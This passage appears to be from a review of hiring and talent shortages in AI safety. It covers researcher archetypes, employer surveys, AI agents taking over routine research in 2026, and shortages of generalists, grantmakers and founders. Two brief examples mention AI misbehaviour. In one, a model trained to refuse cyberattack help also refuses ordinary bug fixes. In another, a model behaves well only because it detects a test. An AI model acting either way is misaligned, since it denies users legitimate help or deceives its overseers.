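A third reader pointed out that each additional person on the same research direction probably achieves less than the one before. If 100 people already worked on interpretability, they would have made most of the easy discoveries, and another Iterator would add little. The reader thought adding people might still be worthwhile if advanced AI was coming soon and the field needed usable results quickly.

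Yams and colleagues agreed that returns fall when a field keeps adding the same kind of person, which was one reason they favoured mixed teams. But they thought AI safety was far from saturated. Their interviewees worked on many different agendas, and each agenda could probably take on more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. They thought saturation would take a few orders of magnitude more people than the reader's figure of 100. They advised training more Iterators and Amplifiers for at least the next few months, but did not claim that the field would never need more Connectors.

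Anthropic's estimate supports MATS on how crowded the field was. In April 2024, it put the number of people in the world working full-time on mechanistic interpretability, the branch its team specialised in, at only about 50. The reader's 100 would have been twice that. The backlog of experiments is weaker evidence about the value of growth. Teams could have kept more people busy, but a sensible team runs its most promising experiments first, so the hundredth on the list may be worth much less than the tenth.

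### Earlier ways of sorting researchers

MATS acknowledged several older schemes but considered its own meaningfully different, especially in how it related to the jobs and grants then available. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), drawing heavily on advice from the researcher Rohin Shah, had divided jobs into research leads and research contributors. In this scheme, leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors by carrying them out quickly. The guide adds that the two roles can't be completely separated, because leads need some skill at execution and contributors have to make choices as a project develops.

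In Rogers-Smith's scheme, a beginning Iterator is roughly a research contributor, but an experienced one may be a lead. Connectors are nearly always leads. Amplifiers have no clear place in the scheme because it covers only people doing the research.

John Wentworth had tried a scheme closer to MATS's own with participants in the program's summer 2022 round. His *MATS Models* (2022) describes teams of a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the theorist put vague ideas into words and then explains the team's work to others. Wentworth built teams this way because people strong in even two of theory, experiment and writing are hard to find. All three members were still supposed to do some of everything.

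Wentworth's experience of recruitment was similar to what MATS's interviewees reported two years later. Experimentalists were the easiest to recruit, because a CV with plenty of machine-learning experience was a fairly good sign. Distillitators could show examples of good writing. Theorists were the hardest to recognise, particularly because most of them were not very good at explaining their ideas. Distillitators only partly resemble Amplifiers, because they help a colleague think and write, while an Amplifier may run a team of ten.

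Two other schemes concern ideas more than jobs. Vanessa Kosoy distinguished "prosers", who rely more on experiments with existing systems, from "poets", who put more weight on solving problems in theory first. Adam Shimi, in work for the AI safety company Conjecture, classified research by how it develops. A "mosaic" is a set of works that fit into a clear structure planned from the start, while a "palimpsest" is a series of attempts at the same idea, each partly overwriting the last. Shimi placed Christiano's and Hubinger's work among the palimpsests because both keep revising their ideas. MATS calls both Connectors, so a researcher can keep revising theories without being an Iterator in MATS's sense.

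### Can anyone sort people reliably?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the three MATS types can be applied consistently. A simple test would be to have two experienced recruiters separately label the same 50 applicants and count how often they agree. A more demanding test would be to check a few years later whether the people labelled as Connectors had opened new lines of research.

MATS described the types as a loose guide, noted that researchers' abilities tend to converge with experience, and left many influential people out of its examples because they did not obviously fit. Some of its classifications are open to dispute. It lists Chris Olah as an Iterator, but Rogers-Smith's guide had named Olah and Christiano as examples of people who set good, novel research agendas, which is close to MATS's description of a Connector.

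Shimi had the same difficulty with mosaics and palimpsests. One researcher, whose work Shimi had classed as a mosaic, replied that he had been rewriting the same ideas about neuroscience and AI for years, with fewer mistakes each time. Shimi agreed that the label was wrong and changed it. According to Kidd, the typical participant in MATS's sixth round was a 26-year-old master's student, who would be even easier to misclassify than a colleague with a large body of published work.

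## 2025: employers ask for people who need little supervision

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed people running AI safety organisations and told its readers that one to three years of relevant experience was often enough. MATS interviewed employers at the end of that year and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that many had no room for anyone who needed close supervision.

### What 38 leaders told 80,000 Hours

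Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders how applicants could prepare, which qualities were hardest to find, and whom they expected to hire over the coming years. Barnes summarised the answers in a newsletter that September.

The leaders had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. A chief of staff helps a leader run an organisation, and 80,000 Hours thought "organisation-building skills" was probably the best name for the mix of abilities this takes.

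The world has plenty of Mandarin speakers and European citizens, but few of them know much about AI safety. 80,000 Hours therefore advised anyone with a background that is scarce in the field to learn about the subject quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* pointed out that some public institutions require citizenship. Shortages like these should be easier to fix than a shortage of experienced researchers, since a person can take an introductory course in weeks but needs years to build a research career.

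Several leaders said that, for jobs outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a person enough about AI to get hired if the person was talented or had spent one to three years building a relevant skill. Leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, and then MATS. They also recommended startups as places to learn operations and engineering. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty, which could include legal work or contributing to public consultations.

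The leaders strongly encouraged applicants to publish their work so that employers could see their abilities. They also recommended going to events, especially in Washington. 80,000 Hours did not report how many leaders gave each answer, so "several" could mean four or fifteen.

### How a shortage of supervisors makes employers choosy

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses, think tanks, government bodies and grantmaking organisations. Most of the discussion was about technical work.

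Teichman's explanation of the hiring problem starts with a shortage of supervision. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but each senior researcher could mentor only a few of them well. Extra money did not change this. If a group can fund six new researchers but its senior staff have time to train only two, it can hire two beginners and must fill the other four posts with people who need little training.

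Employers short of supervisors looked for people, typically experienced researchers, who could set their own research agenda, work independently and contribute immediately. A hiring mistake also hurt these employers more, because a new colleague who turned out to need help would take a supervisor's time away from everyone else.

To avoid hiring mistakes, employers relied most on having worked with the applicant themselves, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they understood. They learned much less from credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references were little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant", according to a quote in the report.

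An invented example shows why a trusted reference is valuable. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and ten of them can work independently. Eight of those ten pass the tests and interviews, but so do 18 of the other 90. That leaves 26 applicants, of whom only 31% can work independently. Now suppose a trusted researcher has worked with all 26, and recommends six of the eight and one of the 18. Six of the seven recommended applicants, or 86%, can work independently.

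The employer is right to use the recommendations, but relying on them is unfair to applicants without the right contacts. If only four of the eight had worked with someone the employer trusted, the other four would lose their chance however good they were. Publishing work, as the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey advised, may get them noticed, but it doesn't show how much help they had with it.

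Fellowships provide the missing reference, because over several months a mentor can see how quickly a fellow works, how well they communicate and whether they choose sensible questions. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he thought many of the program's alumni had succeeded partly because top researchers could vouch for them, although the alumni were also very able to begin with.

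Some of Teichman's interviewees, however, found a three-month fellowship too short a trial to distinguish independent researchers from those who performed well only under close supervision. These employers most wanted to know whether a researcher could work independently, but a fellow with an attentive mentor has few chances to show it.

### Was supervision really the limit?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* accepted Teichman's explanation and reported that BlueDot's research had also found a growing need for senior researchers. The paper estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If each supervisor could take on two of them a year, the field would need at least 1,000 supervisors with time to spare. Some fellows will have other plans or need little help, but training programs could still produce juniors faster than employers could absorb them.

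Other evidence fits less well. Kidd also told Haimes that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety, yet 275 people had applied to mentor in one MATS summer program, which rejected about 80% of them. At least 100 of those rejected, and perhaps 150, were good enough for Kidd to recommend to other programs. Many capable people were evidently willing to guide a beginner for a few months, but perhaps fewer could offer one a permanent job, which is a much larger commitment.

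Many fellowships also admitted fewer people than they had room for, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. A shortage of supervisors can't explain empty places in a program that already has mentors. The organisers may have thought the remaining applicants were too weak, or they may have missed good ones, since programs with thousands of applications have little time to read each one.

Teichman also found that some larger, well-established organisations were an exception, because they clearly had the capacity to take on more staff but internal headcount rules stopped them. A team there may have an experienced supervisor and an excellent applicant and still be unable to hire until someone higher up approves another post.

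For the organisations that do lack supervisors, hiring only independent people could prolong the shortage, because most supervisors in 2030 will be today's juniors. MATS tried to deal with this through its admissions. Kidd said the program chose the applicants who could soonest become research leads and take on others, rather than those the training would improve most. This may increase the number of mentors faster, but MATS, too, then favours people who need relatively little help.

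### Research and production at AI companies

Large AI companies divided technical safety work between researchers, who tested new ideas, and production engineers, who built the successful ones into the models and systems that customers used.

Production work is difficult because a change that makes a model safer can make it worse in other ways. For example, a company might train a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks and then find that it also refuses to fix ordinary security bugs. The engineer has to reduce the model's help with cyberattacks without making it less willing to fix bugs, less accurate or worse at following instructions.

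Interviewees said that nobody could study this work properly outside a leading AI company, and that it required senior engineering skills, usually gained over years in industry. The companies mostly filled these jobs with engineers they already employed, who knew their systems and standards. Someone coming from a fellowship had a better chance of a research job, particularly with specific experience, such as in testing language models.

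A safety team at one of these companies could therefore have been short of engineers and still been unlikely to hire most programmers interested in AI safety. In 2021, Andy Jones encouraged any strong engineer to consider Anthropic. By late 2025, interviewees also wanted people who could navigate a huge shared codebase and coordinate changes with other teams, which few people learn from their own projects.

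### What governance employers said

Teichman warned that the findings on governance rested on a smaller sample. The main gap was in people with both knowledge of policy and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, what powers regulators had or how Congress differed from the executive branch.

Applicants could learn some of this from books, but interviewees thought a sense of political timing, or the ability to get a decision through a bureaucracy, came only from working with people who already had it. Successful candidates could also explain technical subjects to non-specialists, build relationships with people who disagreed with them and accept partial wins. Some strong analysts struggled because they could not do these things.

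Sam Clarke's interviewees made a similar complaint about junior researchers in 2023. The two studies used small samples and may have included some of the same employers. The 80,000 Hours survey also put policy experience among the hardest things to find, but its respondents were more relaxed about how people acquired it and gave "reading lots" as one example.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

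Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies covered different jobs. The leaders who told 80,000 Hours that a short course could be enough preparation were talking about jobs outside technical research, while Teichman's argument about supervision was mainly about technical research. An organisation could hire an events manager with two years of experience and a BlueDot certificate while rejecting a promising researcher because nobody had time to train them.

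The two groups also had different responsibilities. 80,000 Hours described its respondents as both hiring managers and people running organisations, while MATS spoke to more people who led individual teams. A director struggling to run a growing organisation might think first of hiring a chief of staff, while a research lead might think of the next person they would supervise.

The two pieces also had different readers. 80,000 Hours wrote for job seekers, in a newsletter with more than 500,000 subscribers, and pointed them to a job board with over 300 AI safety vacancies. Barnes found it "quite encouraging" that people did not need ten years of experience or a niche skill set. Teichman wrote for people who design training programs and needed to know where candidates fell short. One reader asked where juniors could gain experience, which the report did not cover because it was not a guide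 for applicants.

The newsletter ended more encouragingly than the survey justified. A good chief of staff probably needs more than a couple of years of work experience, and fluent Mandarin is a niche skill by most standards. The leaders also described backgrounds that could be enough to get someone hired, but they did not say that most people with those backgrounds would be.

The one real difference between the studies concerns technical research. The leaders had made an exception to their advice for that field, but Teichman's interviewees were pessimistic about beginners' chances in it unless a known researcher would vouch for them. Neither study included figures on how many beginners employers had recently hired.

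### The forecast that AI would replace junior work

Teichman's interviewees expected AI to make employers even choosier. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that could build a whole software feature by themselves.

Senior engineers used these agents far more effectively than juniors did. They could recognise a bad design and tell the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would want fewer juniors for technical work and more people who had research taste and good strategic judgement, worked well with others, or could direct several AI systems at once.

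In late 2025, as in 2024, employers preferred Iterators to run their experiments. But more than half of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors, who start new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years.

An example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose an experiment takes ten hours of human work: one to choose it, eight to carry it out and one to check the result. If an agent cuts the eight hours to one, the total falls to three hours and the team can run 3.3 times as many experiments. The share of people's time spent on choosing and checking rises from 20% to 67%.

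If the agent could carry out the experiment without help, two hours of human work would remain, so the team could do at most five times as many experiments as before. To make more progress than that, the team would have to choose and check experiments faster, or choose better ones. In this example, a researcher with good taste becomes more valuable, while a beginner who used to spend the eight hours carrying out the experiment has much less to offer.

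The employers' forecast depends on two effects not being very large. If experiments become easier to run, organisations might start many more projects and then want juniors to look after the agents. AI could also improve at choosing and checking, which would reduce the advantage of people with research taste.

One reader asked MATS whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up. The reader found the new report plausible but worried that people would train as Connectors or Amplifiers for jobs that never appeared. The author replied that MATS had not formally assessed this, but that the three types still seemed "pretty solid" and the emphasis seemed to be shifting. AI companies still wanted Iterators, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. They had started looking for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with extremely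 good taste.

The author called the predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested checking again in two years. This was an honest answer but a weak test, because the 2024 report had presented its ranking as valid only at the time and so made few predictions that could have turned out wrong. The 2025 forecasts have dates, and the first can be checked in late 2027.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

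Agents took over routine research work quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covered the company's own use of agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gave the main figures. Between March and October, the share of researchers' tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at deciding what to delegate.

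The results varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A team might once have given the job of watching a training run to its newest member. Inference code is closer to the production work for which AI companies had told Teichman they needed senior engineers, so the results so far fit the pattern the employers predicted.

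OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about the value of agents. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the figure does not show whether respondents imagined losing their most junior colleagues.

The evidence on judgement is less reassuring for people who hope to rely on research taste. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas in the study behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

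Agents still needed a fair amount of help. In September, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work.

The change at OpenAI also happened at Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

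METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, spent 11 weeks examining AI's effect on Anthropic's progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

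Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Safety researchers often work on questions that have no clear answer, such as whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test. They may therefore get less help from AI than these figures imply, at least when deciding whether a result means what it seems to mean.

Scientists in other fields already use AI for some of the choices that employers hoped to leave to people with taste. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The scientists still made the decisions, but AI helped determine which ideas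 they considered.

The employers were therefore right that agents would soon do much of the routine work. Their expectation that judgement would remain scarce had also held up by late 2026, though less clearly. AI could improve at research taste during the several years a student spends developing it.

### Safety employers were still short of people

Better AI agents had not removed the demand for staff. In August 2026, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was held back by a shortage of people, not money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview. METR had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said it could raise the funds it needed and would ideally become many times larger.

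An employer offering that much is presumably looking for people with a strong record, so its shortage is weak evidence about beginners' prospects. Other recruitment in late 2026 also targeted experienced people. Nearly all of the listings in the British AI Security Institute's *Current openings* that October were for leads or senior engineers, or invited general expressions of interest. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed two new mid-to-late-career placements: a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

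Demand for people who need little supervision could grow further if governments require independent audits of AI companies. In November, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported that too few people had the right skills to staff the auditors that a strong law would need, and that training them could take longer than many expected. Until more people are trained, new auditors will probably have to recruit from the same small group of experienced people that METR and the AI companies want.

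## 2025 to 2026: generalists, policy staff and grantmakers

While employers competed for experienced researchers and engineers, some people in the field argued that other staff were even harder to find. Clay wrote in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (August 2025) that leaders broadly agreed research was not the most neglected career in AI safety, but that almost every entry program trained researchers.

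Chris Clay had completed a selective fellowship for pre-university students and then spent six months applying for others without success. Clay's argument drew on about 30 hours of research, and Clay thanked 24 people for sharing their thoughts. The people Clay spoke to strongly agreed that recruiting for roles other than research mattered more at the time, but they differed a lot over which roles. A few thought the field still needed more exceptional researchers.

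Clay's other evidence was weaker. It included a count of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of which were for people outside research, and the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum survey, which ranked leadership first but covered every cause in effective altruism. Clay described all seven of the survey's top skills as management or communications. A commenter objected that leadership, strategy and policy expertise were neither, and that plenty of effort already went into training policy people. The commenter thought nobody had built a similar program for leadership, mostly because nobody knew how to teach it well.

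### How research training could affect other jobs

Clay believed the imbalance sustained itself. Research fellowships accept fewer than one applicant in 20, and those who get in are much more likely to stay in the field. Many of the people who later run organisations or work on policy are therefore former researchers, who may be better at research than at their current jobs. Newcomers see research fellowships as the established way into the field and apply for them, even if they would be better at something else. Employers also treat a fellowship as a sign of commitment, which helps former fellows get non-research jobs.

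Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people want to work on AI safety and ten of them are outstanding managers. If research ability and management ability are unrelated, a program that admits the 50 best researchers will admit an average of 0.5 of the ten. The two abilities are probably somewhat correlated, so the program would admit more than that, but an employer who looks for managers only among its graduates will still miss most of the best ones.

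To show how employers might favour former fellows, Clay imagined two applicants for a senior job managing people. One had gone through MATS, become an AI safety researcher and risen to research manager. The other had an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay thought many employers would consider the first more committed, even if the second had founded an AI safety group in their spare time.

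Someone who had done a lot of hiring replied that they would also choose the former researcher, but for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but could not teach the other applicant enough about the technical work to set priorities well. They had trouble imagining a committed candidate whose commitment didn't show. A former civil servant agreed, and said that the non-technical people they had taught mathematics at an effective-altruism organisation had all dropped out.

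This is a good argument for promoting researchers to manage research, but it hardly applies to a head of finance or a press officer, who can set priorities without following the mathematics. The experienced hirer also gave Clay some support. They had hired four people who looked less committed than Clay's two applicants, and might have passed over two or three of the four if the résumé reader had not recognised what made them stand out.

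Another commenter suggested a fellowship that would place beginners in operations jobs, but saw that employers might refuse because poor operations work can harm the whole organisation, while a weak research fellow mostly wastes a mentor's time. Someone confirmed in a reply that employers were reluctant to take on inexperienced operations staff.

### Hundreds of applications and a handful of candidates

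In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation reported that, in their experience and that of organisations they knew, many research vacancies attracted dozens of qualified applicants. They said vacancies outside research often attracted hundreds of applications, but no more than five from people who were strongly committed to the mission, generally competent and knowledgeable about AI safety. These figures were rough, and the two groups, which were also advertising their residency, did not publish counts from individual vacancies.

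Employers who require several qualities at once can easily end up with few candidates. Suppose that of 400 applicants, a fifth have the skills, a fifth are strongly committed and a quarter know the field well. If these qualities are unrelated, only four applicants have all three (400 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/4). An employer willing to teach newcomers about the field would have 16 to choose from.

Whether organisations should hire people without AI safety experience and teach them the field depends on the job and how long the teaching takes. Kairos and Constellation thought organisations could hire accountants, lawyers and human-resources staff without this experience. But they argued that program managers and people who recruit and develop talent needed to know the field well enough to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss.

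The same month, two people trying to enter the field, one from operations and the other from technology consulting, published the first results of a study of generalist hiring. They had approached about 20 organisations and heard from 12. Their findings came from seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written answer. Most of the respondents worked in field-building or governance. The interviewers asked how employers found staff, how they judged whether someone would fit, which roles and skills were hardest to find, and whether the whole field had a shortage.

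Four respondents said they hired mainly through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. One person who matched candidates with employers said about half the roles they filled each year were close to AI safety operations. But a leader at a small, established research organisation said generalist hiring was not a major problem there, because it had filled its most recent operations vacancy through a referral. The field could therefore be short of generalists without every organisation noticing.

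Employers also disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment first because they could teach a newcomer about the field later. Others put professional skill first because they thought anyone who applied at the field's current salaries was already showing commitment. One respondent considered knowledge of research essential for research managers, while another thought an experienced manager could learn enough in weeks.

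One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The hire learned enough about AI safety in weeks and made the organisation much more effective. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted that this was typical. They thought that learning enough would take a great deal of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who said "weeks" had low standards.

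Another commenter thought the study was as insular as the field it described. It had interviewed only AI safety organisations, which the commenter said preferred to hire insiders and had not asked how older industries solved the same problem. The commenter also argued that these employers wrote bad job descriptions because they could not define their own needs, and that calling everyone outside technical work a "generalist" hid the fact that each of these roles was a specialism. The commenter wanted figures on how much organisations spent on each role rather than another survey of employers' problems.

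The interviewers agreed that they should look at other fields, and said "generalist" was only shorthand. They doubted that past spending would reveal much about present needs. A more basic problem is that spending doesn't capture shortages well, because an unfilled post costs nothing. But the complaint about the label has merit, because "generalist" is as vague as "operations" was in the 2018 survey. A program that trains chiefs of staff may not help an employer who wants someone to run conferences.

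### What experienced applicants found

Later in 2026, the same two interviewers published a second round of interviews, with 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join the field and seven people who led organisations or worked on matching or developing talent. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience in areas such as law, government, technology and communications. Most had got in touch because of the first article, which probably attracted people who had found the move difficult.

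Thirteen of the professionals called it the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Another reached a final interview with someone who did not know about the candidate's earlier submissions. To seven of the professionals, further effort no longer seemed sustainable.

Employers had problems too. One received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Another routinely found at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready to advance immediately. That seems inconsistent with the handful of qualified applicants that Kairos and Constellation described, though the employers may have counted at different points in the hiring process. Some candidates had used AI to tailor their résumés so closely to the job that they could not discuss the experience listed on them.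 One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and which words they used. An outsider may care deeply about the risks of AI and still answer such questions badly. Several professionals thought employers were too cautious, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. A commenter who had worked in regulated financial services said firms there accepted occasional bad hires as a normal part of business and worried more about leaving posts unfilled.

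Applicants bear much of the burden of this caution. The interviewers calculated that if 500 people each spent four hours applying for a job, they would spend 2,000 hours in total. Even if nine in ten let AI do the work, the other 50 would spend 200 hours, or about five working weeks, on one vacancy.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is one applicant's account. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, had spent six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, while advisers assured her that the field needed her skills. She had some promising leads but no paid contract. Advisers had also repeatedly told her to write publicly, but she doubted that this was a good use of time for, say, an operations specialist.

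Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that applicants should demonstrate success in the work they wanted to do, which usually did not involve writing. Another commenter said people should stop claiming that the field was short of generalists, or at least say "highly skilled generalists", because nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job if there were a shortage.

West accepted the point but could not find a good way to say this in a job advertisement. Putting "senior" in the title would discourage talented young people. Inviting anyone who could do a certain task would mostly test applicants' confidence, and requiring them to have done it before would exclude people who could learn. Asking trusted contacts for names worked well but meant never hiring outside his circle. This difficulty helps explain why employers can still fill posts through friends while publicly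 appealing for more people.

### How much is known about each role

In spring 2026, Weronika Zurek gathered every public source she could find on the field's hiring needs from roughly the previous three years. Many of the claims in her review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, trace back to a few people who publish often, particularly at MATS and Coefficient Giving. Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months, and asked more experienced people to check her work. The evidence was much better for some roles than for others.

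| Role | What employers seem to lack | Public evidence by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers, research managers and security specialists | Several rounds of interviews and an analysis of job postings |
| Operations and field-building | Senior staff who also know the field | Several recent accounts by employers and applicants, plus small interview studies |
| Policy and governance | People with both technical and policy skills, and experienced political operators | One detailed set of interviews from 2023; newer data mostly unpublished |
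| Grantmaking | People able to find and judge projects | Mostly statements by current or former staff of one funder |
| Leadership and founding | Probably leaders, possibly founders | Anecdotes, and a 2024 survey that covered other causes too |

Zurek was least sure about policy. The fullest public account was still Clarke's from 2023, and the 2025 MATS interviews had only a small governance sample. BlueDot described an ideal policy lead as someone who had worked directly with government, had a strong network there and could turn technical research into clear memos. This description was a composite from several organisations, so it does not show how many of them had such a vacancy.

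Policy jobs also divide into small separate markets. People who work on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on European policy probably have to live in Brussels. Some government posts require a security clearance or a law or policy degree. Employers in one capital could be desperate for staff while qualified people elsewhere can't find a job, and a survey of the whole field would not show this.

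### Grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that between 30 and 60 people worldwide were deciding which AI safety projects to fund. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. If their number did not grow, each would then be responsible for between $17 million and $33 million a year on average.

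Besides choosing among finished applications, grantmakers write calls for research proposals, look for founders and help applicants plan more ambitious projects, which may make their workload harder to manage. Mendel (2025) wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that when the funder was not doing something outsiders wanted, a likely reason was that nobody had time to think about it much.

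One commenter doubted the shortage of grantmakers because, if about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 of them were grantmakers, there was already one grantmaker for every 28 people. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this comparison wrongly left out people who would work on AI safety if someone funded them, and that finding those people was a large part of a grantmaker's job. The reply is reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily check it because nobody has a good count of such people.

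In May 2026, Coefficient Giving extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied, as it explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Commenting on the piece, the writer Scott Alexander asked why so few had applied when so many bright young people wanted to work for effective-altruist charities. He recalled that Hazell had earlier answered the same question by saying that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander thought the job advertisement should say so.

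The funder's staff did not all describe the job that way. Mendel had written that even junior grantmakers could help develop the technical team's strategy, and Hazell's job at Coefficient Giving had been his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school. Potential applicants could easily have concluded from these mixed accounts either that they were too junior or that nearly anyone capable could apply.

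Several other funders told 80,000 Hours that they were worried about finding enough people to manage the money they expected, which prompted its career profile *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026). Zurek guessed that funders may also be limited by how fast a team can grow without losing quality, though no funder had said it was growing as fast as it could. She noted that Longview Philanthropy had gone from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical team had tripled in the same time.

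### Leaders and founders

Zurek suspected that the field was short of leaders. She found no systematic data, but had heard of a few organisations that had searched for a leader for a long time. A shortage could be hard to see from outside, because when an organisation cannot replace a departing director, a researcher who is not suited to the job may take it out of a sense of duty.

In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, written for Coefficient Giving in December 2025, lukeprog (2025) said that the organization and other funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. One example was policy advocacy in important countries that the field had neglected.

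Few applications could mean that few people can start such projects. It could also mean that capable people did not know a funder wanted them, or did not want to depend on one large donor. Zurek had not found any incubator (an organisation that helps people start new organisations) that reported a lack of promising founders. According to Coefficient Giving, when grantmakers spent time searching outside their usual networks, they found several successful founders. The founder shortage may therefore result partly from the grantmaker shortage.

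### Experience against commitment

Zurek wrote that employers filling senior operations jobs want people who are both experienced and committed to reducing the risks of AI, but mostly find people with only one of these qualities. The same trade-off came up in grantmaking and several other roles.

The organisations BlueDot spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies, so they wanted committed people who would not leave for better pay. Someone who understands the mission but does not share it may also make poor decisions when nobody is checking. The commenter who had run a small AI safety group added that an accountant might be happy to remain an accountant, but a manager with little interest in the field's strategy could later be promoted to a job that required that interest.

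Commitment is different from knowledge of the field, although employers often treat one as evidence of the other. A communications officer can learn about the main organisations and what they do without believing that the work matters, and a public-health official can be very worried about AI without knowing which fellowships employers respect. Several people in AI safety had told one such official that former government staff were too rigid for the field, although her work had often required decisions under great uncertainty.

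A grantmaker in AI governance told Zurek that funders often chose committed junior candidates because experienced candidates from outside did not always turn out well, and good values and initiative did not depend on age. The grantmaker also thought that years of political advocacy taught people less than one might expect, since advocates seldom found out which of their actions had worked. Zurek pointed out that this person had started in grantmaking early in their own career. The argument that experience teaches little is also weaker for operations, where people quickly find out if the payroll is wrong or a conference has no venue.

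Zurek initially thought that organisers of effective-altruism communities were almost the only experienced group outside AI safety to recruit from for field-building. She had come from such a community herself and had still needed a six-month fellowship to learn about the field and meet people in it.

Two commenters disagreed. One pointed out that the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, was about 130 years old and had some four million members, with chapters in every state. Labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements also employed experienced organisers, many of them on LinkedIn. The commenter suggested that AI safety organisations might be looking in the wrong places, and added that if they were content with the candidates they already had, they should say so instead of claiming that no others existed.

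Zurek agreed that such people existed, but said they were hard to find because they had no common job title and no shared community across fields. The problem is finding them more than a shortage of them, and a recruiter could start by contacting the movements the commenter had named. An organiser from one of these movements would still have to learn which AI safety projects deserved support. But much of field-building is running events, recruiting volunteers and keeping local groups going, which these people may do better than anyone the AI safety field has trained.

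A commenter on Marais's account suggested hiring outsiders for a few months to write a communications strategy or improve a recruitment process. The organisation would get some useful work and see how quickly the person learned about the field, and the newcomer would have work to show the next employer.

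## What the samples, questions and incentives leave out

None of the main surveys of AI safety employers drew a random sample. Staff at 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), MATS and similar groups chose whom to ask, and responding was voluntary. They found respondents largely through people they knew, which is also how many AI safety employers hire.

### People the organisers already knew

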